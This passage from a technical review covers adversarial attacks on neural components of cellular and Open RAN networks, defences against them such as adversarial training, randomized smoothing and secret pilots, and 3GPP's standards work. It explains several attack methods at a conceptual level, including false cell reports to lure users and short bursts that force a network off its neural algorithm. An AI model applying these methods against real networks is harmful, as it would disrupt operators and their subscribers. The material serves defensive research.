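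The base station uses a complete message's pilots to correct these rotations, but a perturbation that depends on the phase of each subcarrier would lose its intended shape. To keep the error across the band below a quarter-turn, the attacker would need timing accurate to 2.5 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 75 centimetres. For a 5 MHz signal, 50 nanoseconds would be enough. An attacker can also train a perturbation to tolerate random delays, though this would probably make it weaker.

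An attacker could also use overshadowing to forge a phone's channel report, which would avoid the phase problem because the false report would be a complete message. Erni and colleagues didn't test this. Their attacks replace messages sent before encryption starts. Channel reports stay unprotected after encryption starts, but the base station sends much of the reporting schedule in encrypted messages, so an outsider might have trouble knowing when to send the false report.

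### A cell that exaggerates

A phone or cell can avoid the difficulties of radio by sending a false report, because the phase and strength of the radio wave affect whether the report arrives but not the number in it. The network delivers a false number as it would a true one, with the usual error correction and retransmission. A cell's reports to an Open RAN controller usually travel over a wired link, which makes delivery easier still.

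In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) simulated a network in which different companies run different cells and earn money for each user they serve. A controller uses three apps to move users between cells. The first finds phones with unusually poor service, the second predicts how good the service would be in each neighbouring cell, and the third decides whether to move each phone. In their attack, called APATE, a dishonest cell trains a model to imitate the predictor and uses it to find false performance figures that would make the predictor expect better service in that cell. The cell then reports these figures to attract more users.

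The simulation had six cells and 50 moving users. The cell that sent false reports served an average of 10.61 users, compared with 4.27 when its reports were accurate. That is about 2.5 times as many, an increase of 148 per cent, though Aizikovich and colleagues call it "248.5%" greater. Nearly all the extra users came from one competing cell, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports at once, together they gained users, and the same competing cell lost half of its users.

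APATE attacked a vector autoregression, a linear formula that predicts the next values from a weighted sum of past ones, so it doesn't show that neural networks are especially easy to deceive. Aizikovich and colleagues compared the attack with honest reporting but not with simpler false reports. Because the formula is linear, a cell that just inflated its most influential figures might have gained as many users without a surrogate model.

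They also built a detector called MARRS, which learns what genuine reports look like. For each cell, a neural network called an autoencoder compresses 11 measurements over time into a short summary. MARRS combines this summary with the average summary of the other cells, and a second autoencoder reconstructs the original measurements from the result. If the reconstruction differs too much from the reported measurements, MARRS marks the report as untrusted. A sudden rise in one cell's figures looks more suspicious if nothing has changed in the cells around it.

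MARRS caught every false report in the test and was 99.2 per cent accurate. Its precision was 95.8 per cent, so about one alarm in 24 was false. It therefore flagged about 1 per cent of honest reports, which could mean many false alarms in a large network where cheating is rare. Judging several reports together removed the false alarms in the test, but could miss some attacks.

The comparison with the other cells raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, only from 0.964 to 0.978. Aizikovich and colleagues tested MARRS against APATE but not against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about MARRS could look for figures that attract users and still fit the pattern of honest reports, perhaps by raising them slowly.

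### Compared with jamming

Jamming is simpler than an evasion attack because it needs no surrogate model and no particular phase. In the simulated attack on the Sionna neural receiver, noise needed 8.5 dB more power (about seven times as much) than the directed perturbation to block half the data. In free space, this difference would let an evasion attacker use the same transmitter as the jammer from 2.7 times as far away.

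That advantage assumed that the attacker knew the receiver's weights and could inject the signal directly at its antennas. A stronger amplifier is much easier to get. Noise can also be used more cleverly. If 2 of the 14 symbols in a slot carry pilots, a jammer that puts all its energy into those two raises its power there by

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{14}{2} \approx 8.5 \text{ dB}$$

This happens to equal the advantage of the directed perturbation, which also put most of its power into the pilots. Noise aimed at the pilots might not cause the same number of block errors as the perturbation, but it would be a fairer comparison than noise spread over the whole slot.

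Attacks on decisions compare more favourably with jamming. Aizikovich and colleagues cite earlier work on learned traffic steering in which an iterated gradient attack reduced coverage by up to 50 per cent, while jamming reduced it by up to 25 per cent. In an earlier simulation, the phone that exaggerated its rank delayed others by sending ordinary reports, without using extra transmission power.

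| Method | What the attacker needs | Harm shown | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jamming | Enough power at the receiver | Lost data | Real radios |
| Noise where the base station is silent | Alignment with the base station's grid | Fewer data streams, slower downloads | Real phones in a laboratory |
| Uplink overshadowing | Very fast reaction, slightly more power than the phone | Blocked connections, fallback to 4G | Laboratory and a live base station |
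| False rank report | A subscription and a modified phone | Other phones wait for service | Simulation |
| False cell reports | Control of a cell | Users moved to the wrong cell | Simulation |
| Altered controller data | A malicious app that can write to the database | Missed interference, lower throughput | Radio testbed |
| Perturbation of a neural receiver | The weights and precise injection | Half the data blocks lost | Simulation |

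An attacker who only wants to disrupt service therefore has little reason to use an adversarial perturbation. Overshadowing needs little power, doesn't depend on a neural network and has worked against real phones. Inside information about a network may also be more useful for jamming than for fooling a model. Gajjar and colleagues describe a study in which a subscriber to an Open RAN controller's analytics passed live traffic data to a jammer. The jammer used the data to transmit only at useful moments, which had about the same effect as continuous jamming and used much less energy.

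The possible harm also depends on what the neural component does. If an attack made BT's link-adaptation software useless and BT switched back to the old rules, it would lose the reported 26 per cent gain in throughput, a fall of about 21 per cent from the improved level (1/1.26 is about 0.79). The loss could be larger if the attack used false channel reports, because these could also cause errors under the old rules.

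Evasion is more useful than jamming when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Noise might hide a radar from a sensor, but it can't reliably make a fingerprint classifier accept an impostor as a chosen device. Jamming also can't easily move a competitor's customers to the attacker's own cell. Evasion can be worthwhile for these aims even if it needs more knowledge and better equipment.

### What the operator would notice

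Operators can detect ordinary jamming from measurements that base stations already collect, but the detector needs regular retraining. In *A Demonstration of Self-Adaptive Jamming Attack Detection in AI/ML Integrated O-RAN*, Rahman, Hossen and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses the uplink's signal-to-noise ratio, block error rate and choice of modulation and coding. It labels new measurements automatically and retrains itself on them. On their testbed, its accuracy stayed high as the interference changed, while a detector trained only once did much worse in unfamiliar conditions.

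An evasion attack that destroys data shows up in the same measurements. When Gajjar and colleagues fooled the interference detector, the base station's block errors still rose, so an engineer could see that something was wrong without knowing the cause. If the attacker can also change the stored measurements, this warning may disappear. Gajjar and colleagues also successfully attacked a second version of the detector that used such measurements instead of spectrograms.

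An attack is easiest to miss when its effects look like normal variation. A phone's connection slows on a slightly worse beam, as it does behind a wall. The fourth and fifth premises are therefore harder to satisfy together for attacks on network performance, because an attack that does more harm is usually easier to notice. But an attack on classification can make a sensor miss a radar or a network admit the wrong device while the radio link works perfectly and its error statistics look normal.

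How easily an operator can detect or trace an attack also depends on the method. A hidden transmitter's signal can reveal its position, and the operator can identify the subscription that a dishonest phone uses to send its reports. Overshadowing is harder to detect than a fake base station because it changes nothing that the real base station broadcasts. But Erni and colleagues point out that it can cause unusual numbers of failed connections, rejections and identity requests, which an operator could count.

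Researchers carried out all the attacks on neural components described here as experiments, using simulations, recordings or test networks. The real incidents that Gajjar and colleagues cite involved more familiar weaknesses. A configuration error at Virgin Media O2 exposed the locations of customers' devices, intruders at the Japanese company NTT Com reached information on nearly 18,000 organizations, and malware at SK Telecom led to a leak of almost 27 million user records. None of these incidents involved fooling a neural network in the radio link. Such an attack could have happened elsewhere without being recognized, since an operator could mistake it for poor reception. The incidents also show that intruders can get into telecom companies' systems, and an intruder who reached a controller or a training server could avoid many of the obstacles that a radio attacker faces.

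## Defences, and what the standards require

Access controls can keep an intruder out of a controller or a training server, but they can't stop an attacker's signal from arriving through the antenna. The neural network, or the receiver around it, has to withstand that signal. Robust aggregation and differential privacy protect training, while the defences below mainly protect a trained model in use.

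### Training on attacks

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+r),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation $r$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights $w$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over the training examples.

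The inner problem cannot practically be solved exactly for a large neural network, so the training program runs an attack on every example before it adjusts the weights. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations per example, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Running the trained network takes no extra computation.

In radio, the designer has to choose the attack strength $\varepsilon$ used in training without knowing how far away the attacker will be, and training at a single strength prepares the network only for an attacker at one distance.

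In theory the formula covers every channel the attacker's signal could pass through, because the result is always some $r$. In practice the training program tries only the few perturbations that its own attack finds, and these may not resemble the ones a real channel produces. The formula also includes perturbations that no real attacker could deliver, such as unrelated signals at two receive antennas from a transmitter with only one antenna. The network may lose accuracy on clean signals by learning to resist these.

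A version that fits radio better makes the attacker choose the transmitted signal $d$ instead:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,h,n}\Big[\max_{\|d\|^2 \le P} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\, L\big(f_w(hx + gd + n),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This attacker knows the received signal but only the statistics of its own channel $g$. If the attacker also knows $g$, the maximum is inside the average over $g$, so the loss is the same or higher. Training should draw many channels and vary the power limit $P$.

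### A separate classifier for each strength of attack

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, tested how well adversarial training works when the defender misjudges the attack's power. They used the VT-CNN2 classifier and the RML2016.10a dataset, both from the early attacks on modulation classifiers, and generated attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every real component of the signal by $\varepsilon$. They retrained the classifier on equal numbers of clean signals and signals attacked at $\varepsilon$ = 0.005. Retraining also helped against attacks at 0.0025 and 0.001, but against much weaker attacks the retrained classifier could do worse than the original.

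Their remedy first uses an LSTM network to estimate the strength of the attack as 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimate was correct 72 per cent of the time and within one level 96.75 per cent of the time.

At $\varepsilon$ = 0.005, the original classifier was right about 10 per cent of the time, close to guessing among 11 modulations, and the two-step system about 60 per cent. The abstract's claim that accuracy rose "by up to 50%" therefore appears to mean percentage points, since accuracy rose sixfold. The gain of 30 to 50 per cent claimed in the introduction is over conventional adversarial training, but the 10 per cent figure is for a classifier with no defence.

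The defence reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. On clean signals with a high SNR, the two-step system was right about 76 per cent of the time, less often than the original, and the drop was larger at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

These attacks were not especially weak. In the example signal that Zhang and colleagues plot, no component exceeds 0.02, so changing every component by 0.005 gives a PSR of at least −12 dB.

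They also tested a denoising autoencoder, a network that tries to clean the signal before classification. It was 50 per cent accurate at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and a high SNR, but accuracy fell to about 10 per cent as the attack grew stronger. Averaging six networks, three using I/Q samples and three using the signal's frequency content, gave nearly 50 per cent accuracy under the same weak attack, compared with more than 60 per cent for the two-step system, but the six networks did better at SNRs from −10 to 5 dB.

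Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against another. A two-step system trained on the sign method was only 8 per cent more accurate than the original classifier under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. After training on DeepFool, the system's accuracy rose to 57 per cent at high SNRs.

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker steals the original classifier's weights and the defender then retrains. An adaptive attacker who also stole the new weights could compute a perturbation through the estimator and the classifiers together. For example, the perturbation could make the estimator label the signal as clean, so that it goes to the classifier with no protection. The 60 per cent is best read as resistance to an attack on the previous model. The 2026 test of channel reports by Zhai and colleagues was stricter because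 it used a new attack on the retrained networks.

### A guarantee from added noise

Adversarial training may fail against an attack that nobody tried. *Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain length. The receiver makes many copies of its input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each real component, classifies every copy and outputs the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above 1/2, no perturbation shorter than

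$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.993)$ is about 2.46.

The reason is that noise hides small shifts. Moving the input by $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The classifier most sensitive to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to $r$, and even for that classifier the probability of the original label stays at or above

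$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|r\|/\sigma\big)$$

This is greater than 1/2 whenever $\|r\| < R$. The argument does not depend on any property of the neural network, so it holds for any architecture.

For a window of $M$ samples with an average power of $S$, the guarantee corresponds to

$$\text{PSR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{R^2}{MS}$$

This example uses 128 samples with a power of 1 and smoothing noise with a power of 0.1, 10 dB below the signal. Each sample has two real components, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.224. The receiver has to estimate $p$ from the copies. The table shows the best case, in which all copies get the same label, with 99.9 per cent confidence in the estimate.

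| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p$ | Radius $R$ | Guaranteed PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.34 | −30.6 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.55 | −26.3 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.72 | −24.0 dB |

The early attacks on modulation classifiers used a PSR of −10 dB. A guarantee against that PSR with 1,000 copies would require smoothing noise with about four times the signal's power, and a modulation classifier is unlikely to give the same answer every time under so much noise. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, as does a directed signal's advantage over noise. A longer window gives the classifier more evidence, but at the same noise level and the same $p$, each doubling of the length lowers the guaranteed PSR by 3 dB.

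The guarantee suits radio well in one respect: it depends only on how much of the attacker's energy reaches the receiver, so the attacker's phase, timing, channel and knowledge of the model make no difference. A better-designed attack can't defeat the guarantee within the radius, so an adaptive attacker has to send more power or move closer. Zhang and colleagues consider such guarantees of limited practical use in wireless systems because it is hard to set a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation.

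The guarantee is also only that the label stays the same, not that it was right. It does not cover a backdoor in the classifier, a false report from a phone or a complete forged signal. The basic version covers a single label, while a neural receiver outputs thousands of bits. The method also needs a lot of computation. At a million samples per second, a window of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds, and a receiver that classifies every window would have to run the network 1,000 times in that interval.

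### Looking for the attack in the input

Another defence is to detect attacked signals rather than make the model tougher. The strength estimator built by Zhang and colleagues also separates clean signals from attacked ones. It detected about 99 per cent of the strongest attacks and 96 per cent of the middle ones, but only 76 per cent of the weakest. It also mistook 31 per cent of clean signals for attacked ones. In the two-step system, such a mistake only sends a clean signal to a less suitable classifier, but this many false alarms would make the estimator useless for alerting an operator.

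A power meter is unlikely to detect a perturbation from a single short window. At a PSR of −20 dB, an unrelated signal raises the received power by 1 per cent, but the measured power of a noise-like signal over 128 samples varies by about 9 per cent even without a perturbation.

A receiver that decodes the data can detect attacks better by rebuilding what the phone sent, passing it through the estimated channel and subtracting the result from what arrived. Without an attack, the remainder should be only noise. With an SNR of 20 dB and an attack at a PSR of −20 dB, the remainder has twice the expected energy, which is easy to notice. At an SNR of 10 dB, the same attack adds only 10 per cent, so the receiver has to average over many windows to detect it. The method needs successful decoding, so it doesn't help a sensor that is trying to identify an unknown signal. Interference from a neighbouring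 cell would also cause false alarms.

An adaptive attacker includes the detector in its calculation. If $D$ is the detector's score, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|d\|^2 \le P} \; L\big(f(hx+gd),\,y\big) - \lambda\, D(hx+gd)$$

and raises $\lambda$ until the signal passes. Bahramali and colleagues did something similar, at little cost to the attack, when they disguised perturbations as natural noise. A detector is useful if evading it costs the attacker a lot of power or effect, so a test should report that cost as well as the detection rate on old attacks.

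### Pilots that an attacker can't predict

Secret pilots can make an attacker's signal less effective, though it still enters the channel estimate, divided by the pilot. If each pilot has a secret random phase, this division scrambles the attacker's signal from one subcarrier to the next, so a carefully shaped perturbation becomes something like noise.

The channel estimator simulated by Zhai and colleagues removed about 95 per cent of the noise energy. This suggests that scrambling could weaken an attack by up to 13 dB if it makes the estimator treat the attack as noise. The attacker can respond by transmitting at higher power. In the same simulation, noise aimed at the phone, which requires no knowledge of the pilots, already quadrupled the error in the rebuilt channel.

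Pilots are harder to keep secret on the downlink than on the uplink. A phone and a base station that already share a key could derive a secret uplink pilot from it. On the downlink, many phones measure the same pilots, so all of them would need the secret, including any phone the attacker owns. Giving each of twenty phones its own secret pilot would take twenty times the airtime of a shared one.

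The base station can also secretly vary the pilots' positions, which removes the 8.5 dB advantage that the jammer in the earlier example gained by targeting known pilot symbols. This requires a receiver trained on every pattern and signalling to tell the phone which one applies.

A repeater bypasses both measures because it copies the pilots without needing any information about them. If its extra delay stays within the guard interval, the copy looks like another echo. The repeater can then change the phase of its copy from symbol to symbol, so the channel during the data no longer matches the channel measured on the pilots, wherever the pilots are placed.

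### Monitoring, and falling back on purpose

An operator can keep the conventional algorithm, monitor the neural network, and switch back when it performs badly. This works against unforeseen attacks because the monitoring doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The operator has to maintain both algorithms and, if the neural receiver uses fewer pilot signals, restore the full set before switching back.

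Monitoring a model's performance requires a trustworthy reference. A phone that checks its predictions of channel state information (CSI) against later measurements will not detect an attacker who corrupts those measurements consistently, because the predictions and the measurements will both be wrong. Block errors at the base station are harder to fake, but they reveal only attacks that destroy data. If monitoring does detect a problem, switching to a conventional algorithm helps only when that algorithm is less vulnerable than the model.

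An adaptive attacker can either keep the damage just below the level that triggers the fallback or trigger the fallback deliberately. Suppose the network stops using its neural channel reports after three bad ones in a row, 40 milliseconds apart, and waits ten seconds before trying them again. An attack on the pilots requires about 70 microseconds of transmission per report. Three bursts, totalling about 0.2 milliseconds, would then switch off the neural network for ten seconds, and the attacker could repeat this indefinitely.

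An attacker who forces a fallback to the conventional algorithm removes at most the neural network's advantage over it, but needs very little energy to do so. A better rule is to run both algorithms on the same stored signal and switch only if the conventional one does better. Interference that hurts both equally then no longer forces a fallback, but the base station has to process the signal twice whenever it checks.

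### What a defence should have to pass

Published defences are hard to compare because their tests differ so much in difficulty. Four conditions would make a reasonable minimum for such tests, and attacks and defences described earlier show what goes wrong when each one is missing.

| Condition | What an easier test would have missed |
|---|---|
| An adaptive attack, computed against the defended model | A new attack on the retrained channel-report networks did more damage than the old one |
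| Noise of equal power as a baseline | The first gradient attacks on neural receivers were faulty |
| Channels that neither the defender nor the attacker has seen | Perturbations of neural receivers did much less damage on new channels |
| A link-level measure, such as BLER or data rate | One way of retraining channel-report networks gave a lower error under attack but also a lower data rate |

The adaptive attack is the hardest to get right, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. Some simple checks catch faulty attacks. More steps should not make the attack worse, and an attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the defence still holds when the attacker's signal has far more power than the legitimate one, the attack is almost certainly broken. When the defence uses random numbers, the tester should average the attack's gradient over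 many draws. When gradients vanish, as they did in the LDPC decoder, the tester should try another loss or a search that needs no gradient.

For a classifier that monitors the spectrum, the equivalent of a link-level measure is the harm its mistakes cause, such as the share of radar pulses that commercial transmissions disturb. The tester should also repeat each measurement without an attack, because the defended model will process clean signals nearly all the time.

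### What 3GPP has decided about poisoning

Operators and manufacturers can ignore all of these defences unless a customer, a regulator or a standard requires them. 3GPP's technical reports can't require them, and 3GPP's drafting rules prohibit the binding use of "shall" in those reports.

3GPP's security group, SA3, studied AI in the radio network for Release 18. Its draft report, TR 33.877, *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), covers three uses: saving energy by switching off cells, balancing load between cells, and handing phones from one cell to another. Signal classifiers, neural receivers and CSI compression are outside its scope.

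Data poisoning is one of the two key issues in the November 2022 draft. According to the draft, an attacker could control some of the phones and base stations that supply data, which could cause outages, denial of service or poor performance. The entry under potential security requirements is "N/A", with a note that countermeasures are "left to the implementation" because the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm and several algorithms could serve each use.

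This reasoning came from Ericsson's *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022), a company proposal from the month before. Ericsson also argued that an attacker would not know the algorithm or what it was used for, and might be unable to tell whether the attack had worked. The group softened this claim in the November draft, where it accepted that the attacker may have some knowledge and called this a "grey box" instead of a black box.

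The group prepared the report for approval in May 2023. The cover sheet, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), lists no outstanding or contentious issues. In June 2023, 3GPP placed the report under change control as version 18.0.0. The study is therefore finished, but the report imposes no obligations.

The argument for leaving countermeasures to manufacturers is only partly convincing. The best way to filter training data depends on the algorithm, but whatever the algorithm, a standard could limit how much of a training set may come from one subscription, or require a record of each example's source or a test on trusted data before a new model goes into service. The assumption that attackers can't judge their success is also doubtful, since the simulated spectrum attacker learned a great deal just by listening for acknowledgements.

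### The 6G security study and other bodies

SA3 is now studying security for 6G in TR 33.801-01. Version 0.3.0 of the draft, 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), dates from February 2026 and lists seven areas:

1. Security architecture
2. The radio access network
3. Communication between devices and the core network
4. The core network, interconnection and roaming
5. Authentication of subscribers
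6. Access to network functions by outside applications
7. Data collection for security monitoring

The draft has no area for AI. Its area on the radio network lists the security of the lower layers, where pilots and channel reports belong, for further study. The draft allows for more areas, so the group can still add one for AI.

Several companies had tried to add it. At the February meeting, SA3 merged six proposals into *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), whose 14 sponsors included Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile. According to the meeting's record, 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), the group "noted" the proposal, meaning it acknowledged the document without approving it. It also noted a proposed area on the security of 6G's data framework and ZTE's proposal to bring lower-layer security into the area on the radio network.

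Approval might not have done much to protect the radio link. The proposed area covers the AI mechanisms in two other 6G studies, one on system architecture and one on application support, but doesn't mention the studies of the radio interface. An earlier proposal to 3GPP, from 2025, would have included threats "to and from" the use of AI but declared the design and security of the algorithms themselves outside 3GPP's scope. On that reading, a standard could require a base station to authenticate the source of a model without requiring any test of how easily a perturbation fools the model.

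The group also disagrees about whether the study needs an attacker model. In February, ten organizations, including Nokia, Huawei and Samsung, supported removing the annex that contains it, while nine, including Ericsson, Vodafone and NTT DOCOMO, wanted to keep it. They agreed that Ericsson would bring an example to the next meeting. The attacker model matters for AI on the radio link because a robustness requirement means little until someone states the attacker's power, knowledge and channel.

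Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* predicts that SA3 will define standards for the security of AI systems. This is a manufacturer's expectation, not a decision by SA3. The article also names ETSI and the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for Open RAN, among the bodies whose work has to fit with 3GPP's. ETSI's TR 104 051 is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't set requirements. The O-RAN Alliance publishes its threat analysis separately from its security requirements, so a supplier isn't obliged to defend against a threat just because the analysis includes it.
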